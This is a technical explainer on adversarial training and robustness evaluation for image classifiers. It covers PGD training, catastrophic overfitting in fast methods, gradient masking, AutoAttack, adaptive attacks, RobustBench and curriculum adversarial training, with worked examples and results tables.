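Mądry and colleagues wrote the inner maximisation, which PGD approximates, and the outer minimisation over the classifier's weights as a single objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, S for the set of changes the threat model permits, and E for the average over labelled images (x, y). If the average worst-case loss is close to zero, the classifier does well on every permitted version of almost every image, so it can withstand any attack that stays within S, including attacks not yet invented. However, this guarantee requires the true maximum loss for each image, and PGD gives only a lower bound on it.

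### One training iteration

The two-input classifier from the previous section shows what a single iteration does. Its weights are (2, −3), the input is (0.5, 0.2) with the label +1, and the budget is 0.1.

1. With the weights fixed, PGD moves the input to (0.4, 0.3). The score falls to −0.1 and the loss rises to 0.744.
2. The program computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights. It is −0.525 × (0.4, 0.3), or about (−0.210, −0.157), where 0.525 is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label.
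3. The program moves the weights against the gradient. With a learning rate of 1, they become about (2.210, −2.843).

The score on the altered input is now 0.031, so the prediction is correct, and the loss has fallen to 0.678. The signs of the weights have not changed, so (0.4, 0.3) is still the worst input in the box and 0.678 is the new worst-case loss. An ordinary update on the original input would have lowered the worst-case loss only to 0.691. In a neural network, however, changing the weights usually changes the worst input.

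### Danskin's theorem

The weight update treats the altered input as fixed, although the worst input depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives conditions under which this is correct. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights changes continuously, and that a single change δ* gives the highest loss. Then

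∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

The gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights is the ordinary gradient at the worst input. A small change to the weights may shift the worst input slightly, but the loss was already at its highest there, so the shift has almost no effect on the loss.

Neural networks break these conditions in several ways. Two common components, ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero) and max-pooling units (which keep only the largest of several numbers), put kinks in the loss, so its gradient can jump. Mądry and colleagues replied that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only local maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out. Mądry and colleagues argued that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which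 PGD's result is the highest point. The update then lowers the loss on that adversarial example, though not necessarily on all of them.

A more serious problem arises when several changes tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues claimed that a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. A simple case shows how the claim can fail. Suppose two altered versions of an image have losses of 1 + a + b and 1 − 2a + b, where a and b are weights that both start at zero. The losses tie at 1. The gradient of the first is (1, 1), so a step of 0.1 against it makes both weights −0.1. The first loss falls to 0.8, but the second rises to 1.1, which raises the worst-case loss. A smaller step would still raise it, but by less. Lowering b alone by 0.1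 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

Close ties may well be common, since PGD's 100,000 restarts found many separate maxima with similar losses. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that looks for a direction to lower the worst-case loss even when there are ties, and networks trained with it on CIFAR-10 gained robustness faster early in training. Yet ordinary PGD training gave better results for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of the signals between layers), and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that training converges with approximate maximisers, but only by assuming that the gradients change smoothly. The main evidence that the updates work is therefore experimental.

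### The 2017 results

Mądry and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the following results. Perturbation budgets are on the usual pixel scales of 0 to 1 for MNIST and 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.3 | 8 |
| Attack used in training | 40 steps of 0.01 | 7 steps of 2 |
| Clean accuracy after ordinary training | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 98.8% | 87.3% |
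| Accuracy against FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Accuracy against the strongest attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Accuracy against PGD examples made on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The strongest attack on MNIST took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. The strongest on CIFAR-10 was the 20-step attack that had reduced the ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 3.5%. The last row shows results for attackers who don't know the network's weights and have to train a substitute.

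Part of the MNIST result comes from thresholding pixel brightness, which suits black-and-white digits. The researchers found that the robust network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. These filters acted as thresholds, setting every pixel below a certain value to zero. An attacker who can raise a black pixel by only 0.3 may not get it past the threshold. But when the researchers built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

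### A network too small for its opponent

Robust classification is harder than ordinary classification because the boundary between two classes has to avoid the whole box around each image. To measure how much network size matters, Mądry and colleagues trained a series of MNIST networks, each twice the size of the last. The smallest had two filters in its first layer and four in its second. Even the small networks became accurate with ordinary training, but when trained on PGD examples, they assigned every image to the same class.

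A network that ignores the image and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% is useless as a classifier, but no attack can change its output. Its loss is log 10, or about 2.30, on every image, altered or not. If a network is too small to get its worst-case loss below 2.30, this constant output is the best it can do under the min-max objective.

Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised the clean accuracy of the PGD-trained network from 79.4% to 87.3%, but its accuracy against the 20-step attack rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

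### An opponent too weak for its network

Mądry and colleagues also trained the wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with the same budget. It correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered images, 95.1% of FGSM examples and 0.0% of PGD examples. FGSM had therefore made images easier for this network to classify. FGSM uses the correct label to decide which way to move each pixel, so the resulting pattern can reveal the label. Mądry and colleagues call this label leaking and attribute it to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a particular answer because the network learned to associate the two in training.

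With a small enough budget, the loss is nearly linear within the box, so FGSM finds almost the same examples as PGD, and training on them works. Training on FGSM examples fails at larger budgets, which matters more because PGD takes much more computation.

### What the search costs

Each gradient calculation takes a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Ordinary training needs one of each per weight update. An attack with K steps adds K more of each, for a total of K + 1. Seven-step PGD therefore takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and single-step FGSM takes about twice as much.

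Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) reported timings in *Fast is better than free* that closely match this. On the same hardware, one epoch on CIFAR-10 took 13.1 seconds with one forward and backward pass per update, 25.4 seconds with FGSM and 104.9 seconds with seven-step PGD.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) avoids the extra passes by computing the gradients for the weights and the pixels in the same backward pass, which takes little extra computation. The program updates the weights and the altered images together and repeats this *m* times on the same batch, so the altered images become more damaging over the repeats. To keep the total computation the same, it makes only 1/*m* as many passes through the data.

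| Repeats (*m*) | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy against 20-step PGD with 10 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.45% | 33.41% |
| 4 | 87.83% | 40.73% |
| 8 | 85.96% | 46.33% |
| 10 | 83.94% | 45.94% |

With eight repeats, the network was about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. When Wong and colleagues ran both programs on their own hardware, the free method took 674 minutes and the original took 4,966.

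They also noticed that the free method starts each search from the previous batch's changes instead of from the unaltered image. They suspected this was why the free method worked and FGSM training didn't, so they tried FGSM from a random starting point. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8, tested with 50 PGD steps and 10 restarts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD | Minutes |
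|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that one-step training with a random start is as effective as PGD training, but PGD is 4.6 points ahead in their own table. Only a small part of the time they saved came from using the weaker one-step attack. They also adopted faster low-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer passes through the data. With these techniques, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes and one-step training reached it in 6.3. Faster training methods and a different network cut the original 4,966 minutes by a factor of more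 than 280, and the one-step attack cut the remaining time by a factor of less than three.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two results of 0.00% in the table come from a sudden failure during training, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A network trained with a one-step attack first becomes moderately robust, then loses all its robustness to multi-step attacks, often within one epoch (a pass through the data). In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with a budget of 8, and it collapsed at around epoch 23.

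| | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy against FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment measures how closely the loss gradient at an image agrees in direction with the gradient at a random point in the box around it. It is 1 if the loss is linear within the box, and about 0 if the two gradients are at right angles. The collapse proceeds as follows:

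1. Early in training, the loss is nearly linear around each image, so one full step finds almost the worst input. Until the collapse, the average loss on PGD examples was never more than 5% above the loss on FGSM examples.
2. The network then learns features that bend the loss surface. A full step now overshoots the peak and lands where the loss is low.
3. FGSM's examples no longer do any damage, so the network is in effect training on easy images. Its clean accuracy and its accuracy against FGSM both rise.
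4. The high losses lie between the original image and the end of the step. Training never samples that region, so nothing pushes the network to correct them.

The one-pixel loss from the previous section, 1 + 4δ − 40δ², has this shape.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also reproduced the collapse in a very small network, with one layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small random noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in deep networks.

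### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues believed that a random start helps because it spreads the training examples throughout the box, whereas plain FGSM places them only at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples moved to the nearest corner. Accuracy against PGD was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so covering the inside of the box did not help.

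They argued instead that a random start makes the total change smaller, and the loss is closer to linear over shorter distances. Part of the step undoes the random displacement, and projection removes whatever leaves the box. For a budget of 8 and a step of 10, the average Euclidean length of the change is about the same as for a plain FGSM step of 7. When they stopped both runs before any collapse, plain FGSM training with a step of 7 reached 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start.

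A random start therefore only postpones the problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest workable budget from 6 to 9, but at 10 the robust accuracy was again 0%. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, at even larger budgets. Training longer has a similar effect to increasing the budget. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

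A collapsed network can recover if training switches to a stronger attack. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a run that used plain FGSM but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust. Training with only a random start failed after about 15,000 batches.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented collapse even with a budget of 32. But the penalty depends on a gradient, so minimising it requires differentiating a second time, which made training about three times slower than with plain FGSM.

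### Adjusting the step to the curve

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how the loss surface bends. They attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths. The network, trained with a step of 8, resisted a step of 6 but often failed against a step of 2. It had learned to handle changes of particular sizes, a problem they call epsilon overfitting.

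SORA estimates where the peak is and adjusts the step to match. In the one-pixel example, the slope is 4 at the start and 0.8 after a step of 0.04, so 20% of the slope remains. If the slope keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches zero at 0.04/(1 − 0.2) = 0.05, which is exactly where the peak is. For whole images, SORA does the same calculation with a fixed number in place of the 0.04 and caps the result. It then gives each pixel a random step between zero and the estimated length.

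SORA needs the gradients at the starting point and at the altered image. Training already computes the first for the attack and, except for one layer, the second for the weight update. SORA sets the next step using a running average from earlier batches, so it needs no extra passes. Falling agreement between the two gradients also gives early warning of a gap between accuracy against FGSM and accuracy against PGD. In one FGSM run, agreement began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the gap became visible.

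On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always chose the longest permitted step, which suggests that the loss was already straight enough. SORA made much more difference on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images. With a budget of 8, it reached 35.5% accuracy against AutoAttack, while two earlier remedies, N-FGSM and AAER, each reached 1.9%. Teymourian and colleagues ran each earlier method with the single best configuration from its own paper. They searched for better settings but found none that worked on PathMNIST without greatly reducing accuracy on other datasets. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the gap was much smaller, with SORA at 18.6%, AAER at 17.2% and N-FGSM at 15.5%.

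### Why training does not undo the collapse

A curved loss surface explains why FGSM misses the damaging inputs, but not why the weights don't return to the robust position they held an epoch earlier. Pan (2026) studied this in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* by saving a network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

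Pan also saved a running average of the weights, in which each new set counts for 0.05%, so after 100 batches the new weights make up only about 5% of the average. The averaged network kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. Pan then measured the training loss and the robustness along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Because the training loss changes so little along the line, its gradient barely pushes the weights back.

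This result is hard to reconcile with the jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed, because such a jump would normally come with a much lower training loss. Pan used label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than fully confident in the correct label. This keeps the loss fairly high even for correct answers, so it may hide part of the drop in loss.

To counter collapse, Pan checks accuracy against ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch, and resets the weights to their running average if that accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value. The underlying method uses a one-step attack and penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and its altered version. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy against AutoAttack.

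The reset acted in only one of those four runs, so the evidence for it is weak. That run ended at 50.6% accuracy with a threshold of 8 points. Raising the threshold to 10 delayed the reset by an epoch, and final accuracy was only 7.9% because the average had already deteriorated. The reset also can't recover plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights. One run without the reset collapsed on the test images while its accuracy on the held-out images stayed high, so the check would have missed the collapse.

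### Fast methods compared

Published results for fast methods are hard to compare because researchers use different networks and training schedules. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty methods under the same conditions, three times each. All the methods in the table use averaged weights. LIET removes information about the label from the attack to prevent collapse, and NuAT penalises differences between the outputs for original and altered images.

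| Method | Training time on CIFAR-10 (seconds) | AutoAttack accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7,027 | 50.5% | 26.9% |
| GradAlign | 5,612 | 48.0% | 25.4% |
| NuAT | 2,937 | 50.1% | 14.4% |
| LIET | 2,605 | 50.0% | 26.6% |
| Free training | 1,979 | 44.3% | 21.8% |
| FGSM with a random start | 1,902 | 43.1% | 21.4% |

LIET came within half a point of PGD on both datasets in well under half the training time. Pan's later method scored 27.15% on CIFAR-100, slightly above PGD, and took about half as long to train.

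The averages can hide collapses because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best on held-out images, which may predate the failure. Even so, across each method's three CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 points for FGSM with a random start and 25.3 points for ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to stay linear, compared with 0.15 points for PGD.

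## How robustness is measured and why some figures were too high

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every change the threat model permits. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run an attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. But the attack can miss an adversarial example, and the classifier then gets credit for an image it could get wrong. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that the measured figure is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy for the same images.

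Running several attacks gives a tighter bound on robustness if the results are combined image by image. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1, 2 and 3 out of ten, and another on images 3 and 4. Separately, they give robustness figures of 70% and 80%. Neither attack succeeds on the other six images, so the combined figure is 60%. Averaging the two figures would give 75%, a worse estimate than the first attack's 70%.

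### One network under several attacks

For *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on ten-step PGD examples from CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. They then tested it with progressively stronger attacks, the strongest of which was AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks.

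| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 85.04% |
| FGSM | 56.96% |
| PGD-20 | 49.12% |
| PGD-100 | 47.51% |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% |

The choice of test can also change which method looks better. Adding a module called CIFS, which suppresses some of the network's internal signals, raised accuracy by 2.2 points against PGD-20 but lowered it by 0.6 points against AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues' own module led by 9.5 points under PGD-20 and by 3.0 points under AutoAttack.

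PGD-20 is very similar to the ten-step attack used in training, so withstanding it is weak evidence that a network is robust. The network may have learned to resist only that kind of search. In the extreme case, Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network withstood FGSM but not PGD.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but gradient attacks fail to find them because the gradients are misleading. Rounding the input is a simple way to cause it. If the two-input classifier with weights (2, −3) rounds each input to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score, a tiny change to either value in the input (0.5, 0.2) has no effect, because the rounded values stay the same. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps between rounded values, where it doesn't exist, so PGD with a budget of 0.1 never moves from its starting point.

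The adversarial example (0.4, 0.3) still exists. It is within the budget, rounding leaves it unchanged, and its score of −0.1 gives the wrong prediction. A random starting point has only a 1 in 16 chance of rounding to it, and with thousands of pixels the chance is usually far smaller.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a way around this called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack rounds the input when it computes the score but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient. In the example, the gradient again has the signs (−1, +1). With steps of 0.04, PGD first reaches (0.46, 0.24), which still rounds to the original input. The second step reaches (0.42, 0.28), which rounds to (0.4, 0.3), and the attack succeeds.

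Researchers had proposed defences of this kind. One reduced the number of colour levels in an image. Another, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its developers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%. With adversarial training, the reported figure was 80%, but the network had trained against a weak attack, and a stronger one reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

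Randomness can also hide the gradient. One defence randomly switched off units in the network, and its developers tested it with a single gradient step. Since each gradient reflected only one random draw, Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step of their attack, a technique called expectation over transformation, and accuracy fell to 0%. Long chains of computations, such as a search that cleans the image before classification, are a third cause because they can make gradients vanish or explode.

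Masking can also be accidental, as with the classifier whose scores were so large that the calculated gradient was zero. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs:

- a one-step attack does better than a multi-step attack;
- an attack that doesn't use gradients does better than one that does;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none;
- a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful, or an unlimited budget leaves accuracy above zero.

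The last sign appeared in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on machine-read ballots. One network kept 16% accuracy against an iterative attack that could change every pixel to any value. Such an attack could replace the image entirely, so the result showed that the search was failing.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 machine-learning conference ICLR. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker who knew the network's weights, but none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks completely broke six of these, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh.

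The partly broken defence, Defense-GAN, replaces each input with the closest image that a trained generator can make. The idea is that a generator trained on real digits cannot reproduce the adversarial change. But Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect replacement step would leave unchanged. The actual step altered them, so the defence held up partly because its search for the closest image was imprecise. A second attack succeeded 45% of the time.

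The attacks failed to disprove the original claims for only two defences, both of which used adversarial training. One was Mądry and colleagues' method, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other trained a second network partly on adversarial examples made against a first. It kept only 15% accuracy at about half the budget, but its developers had tested it properly and claimed little more than that. A defence whose claim was not disproved may still be weak, and a better attack may exist.

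### What each part of AutoAttack catches

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that researchers would no longer have to choose attack settings for each defence. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that have withstood the earlier ones:

1. The first is Auto-PGD (APGD), Croce and Hein's self-adjusting version of PGD, with the usual cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them if fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, which prevents failures caused by a badly chosen step size.
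2. The second is APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It aims at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn, and catches networks whose large scores make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.
3. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction instead of the highest loss within the budget. It can succeed on some networks with masked gradients.
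4. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes in square patches and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's output scores, so it can succeed when the gradients are useless.

For a correctly classified image, the basic DLR loss is minus the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest. Scores of 5, 4 and 1 give −1/4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, so inflating a network's scores can't make the gradient vanish.

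The results for five networks show why one attack isn't enough to measure robustness. The perturbation budget is 0.3 for MNIST and about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale for the others.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
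| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.90% |
| Replacement for the cross-entropy training loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.40% |
| *k*-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.40% |

In the last network, each layer keeps only its largest signals and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image can abruptly change which signals remain, so the gradient is unreliable for finding adversarial examples. FAB found no adversarial examples for this network, while Square Attack found more than either version of APGD.

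Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest 49 networks that had no random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one network, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, the original result was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's, but that test had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The most robust networks still used variations or fine-tuning of adversarial training.

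Some researchers run a shortened version of AutoAttack to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses 40 steps instead of 100, which raises the reported accuracies by about half a point. This matters little when comparing networks tested the same way, but the figures aren't directly comparable with full AutoAttack scores.

### Attacks designed for a particular defence

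Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test because a fixed set of attacks can't be suited to every new defence. Developers can also adjust a defence, deliberately or not, until it does well on a test they know in advance. An adaptive attack avoids this problem because the tester designs it after the defence is finished, using full knowledge of how that defence works.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* works through attacks on thirteen defences from leading conferences. The researchers read each paper and its code to find what might be stopping an attack. They then chose a loss that was easy to raise and increased only as the attack came closer to success, tried a suitable search method, and revised both after each failure. They substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences. Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but many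 had reused one designed for an earlier defence.

A more recent case shows how far AutoAttack can fall short. The defence "ensemble everything everywhere" adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions, makes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines these predictions using a rule called CrossMax. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested it on 100 images from each dataset, adding improvements to their attack one at a time.

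| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Replacing CrossMax with a simple average while making the examples | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

An existing check would have suggested that the attack in the original evaluation was too weak. The check retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. A sound attack should always succeed, but the original one succeeded only 60% of the time.

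Attacks can also contain errors. In the first version of this evaluation, the attack ran in several stages and measured the budget from the end of the previous stage instead of from the original image, so the total change could be ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the mistake, and the table gives the corrected results. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

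*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving language-model agents a defence's paper and code and asking them for images that would defeat it. In the published version, the strongest group of agents broke 87% of the defences rewritten as teaching exercises and 37% of those in their original research code. Adaptive attacks can therefore be at least partly automated, and newer models would probably break more defences.

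### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy against AutoAttack, using fixed perturbation budgets so that scores are comparable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models across RobustBench's four adversarial leaderboards.

| Dataset | Norm | Budget | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum | 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 0.5 | 20 |
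| CIFAR-100 | Maximum | 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet | Maximum | 4/255 | 30 |

RobustBench also has leaderboards for common corruptions, which are naturally occurring image faults with no attacker involved.

Croce and colleagues set three restrictions to keep out defences that AutoAttack can't test reliably. A classifier's gradients must generally be non-zero, it must give the same output every time for the same image, and it must not run an optimisation search while classifying. The second rule would exclude "ensemble everything everywhere". These rules make the scores more reliable, but they also exclude any defence that needs randomness or a search, even if it improves robustness.

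Each entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, so the organisers can run the test themselves. They may temporarily list a model without a copy, but they mark it as unverified. If another attack gives a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows that figure as well.

AutoAttack warns the user if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks finish, which is a sign of gradient masking. The *k*-winners-take-all network triggered this warning. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on it from 30 random starts instead of one, its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

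The adversarial leaderboards don't cover small visible patches, changes to only a few pixels, or attackers who can choose among several norms. Bunzel points out that papers on robust models rarely report how accurate a comparable ordinary network is, so readers can't tell how much the training reduced accuracy. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

### Tested and certified robustness

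Certified robustness, which RobustBench doesn't report, is the share of images for which a proof rules out any adversarial example within the budget. It is a lower bound, because an image may be robust even if the method can't prove it. Certified figures can be close to those measured by attacks. For one MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein report a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 93.96%, so the true value lies between them. But certified figures are often far too low, especially for networks that were not trained for certification, and exact methods are too slow for large networks.

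## Making the attack stronger as training proceeds

Standard adversarial training keeps the attack equally strong in every epoch. Early in training, the classifier can barely tell the classes apart, so it may learn little from very hard examples. Some researchers therefore begin with a weak attack and strengthen it during training. They took the idea from curriculum learning, which presents training data in order from easy to hard. Progressive growing does something similar for GANs by raising the image resolution in stages.

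Three methods from 2018 to 2020 differ mainly in what makes the attack stronger.

| Method | Measure of difficulty | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum adversarial training (2018) | Number of PGD steps | Validation accuracy stops rising |
| Dynamic adversarial training (2019) | How close PGD has come to a local maximum of the loss | A target that tightens every epoch |
| Friendly adversarial training (2020) | Number of steps PGD needs to cause a mistake | The classifier becomes harder to fool |

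### Adding steps when accuracy stops rising

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, used the number of PGD steps, k, to set the strength of the attack. Their version of PGD starts at the original image and takes steps of ε/k, so a pixel moves by the full budget only if every step goes in the same direction. With k = 1 the attack is FGSM, and with k = 0 the image stays unaltered. Training consists of a series of lessons:

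1. In lesson k, the classifier trains on examples made with k steps.
2. After each epoch, the program attacks a separate validation set with every number of steps from 0 to k. It counts the images that the classifier gets right every time.
3. If this count has not risen for ten epochs, the program restores the weights from ten epochs earlier and moves on to lesson k + 1.
4. Training ends after the hardest lesson, which uses seven steps for CIFAR-10.

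Cai and colleagues found that later lessons could undo earlier ones. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, one network's accuracy against six-step PGD rose to almost 100% by the end of lesson 7, then fell below 10% by lesson 9. To counter this, they used batch mixing, which fills each batch with equal numbers of examples at every strength from 0 to k.

Mixing prevented the forgetting but left a more serious weakness. On CIFAR-10, a large network called DenseNet-161 learned to resist only the attacks used in its training. It correctly classified 73.05% of images against every attack of up to seven steps, but only 1.20% when Cai and colleagues added stronger attacks, including PGD with up to 100 steps.

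Cai and colleagues therefore rounded every pixel to 4 bits, or 16 brightness levels, before the trained network classified an image. These levels are about 16 apart on the 0 to 255 scale, so with a budget of 8, each rounded pixel usually has only two possible values. They reasoned that a stronger attack would then often produce the same rounded image as a weaker one.

The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that DenseNet-161 got right against every attack they tried.

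| Training | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.18% | 47.04% |
| Mixed strengths, no curriculum | 33.82% | 35.33% |
| Curriculum only | 41.40% | 61.25% |
| Curriculum and mixing | 1.20% | 69.27% |

The paper's main result compares the full method with rounding, at 69.27%, to standard training without rounding, at 46.18%. This choice of baseline matters little, because rounding added less than one point to standard training. But without rounding, the curriculum did worse than standard training, both with and without mixing.

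This dependence on rounding is a reason for caution, because rounding can mask gradients. Cai and colleagues tested with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack (another gradient method) and adversarial examples made on other networks. They do not describe an attack designed to bypass the rounding, such as the backward pass differentiable approximation that Athalye and colleagues introduced the same year.

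### Measuring how far an attack has got

More steps do not always make PGD stronger, because it can overshoot the point of highest loss. Yisen Wang and colleagues raised this objection to the curriculum in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. With the earlier one-pixel loss, 1 + 4δ − 40δ², and a budget of 0.1, two steps of 0.05 end at the highest loss, 1.1, but three steps of 0.033 overshoot it and end at 1.089.

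Wang and colleagues instead measured how much further the loss could rise. Let δ be the current change to the image and g the gradient of the loss at the altered image. If the loss were linear from there on, switching to another permitted change δ′ would raise it by the sum of gᵢ(δ′ᵢ − δᵢ) over all pixels. Their measure, the first-order stationary condition, is the largest such rise:

c = max over δ′ in the box of Σ gᵢ(δ′ᵢ − δᵢ)

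Only the part with δ′ depends on the choice of δ′. As in FGSM, that part is largest when every δ′ᵢ equals ε · sign(gᵢ), which makes it Σ ε|gᵢ|. Therefore

c = Σ (ε|gᵢ| − gᵢδᵢ).

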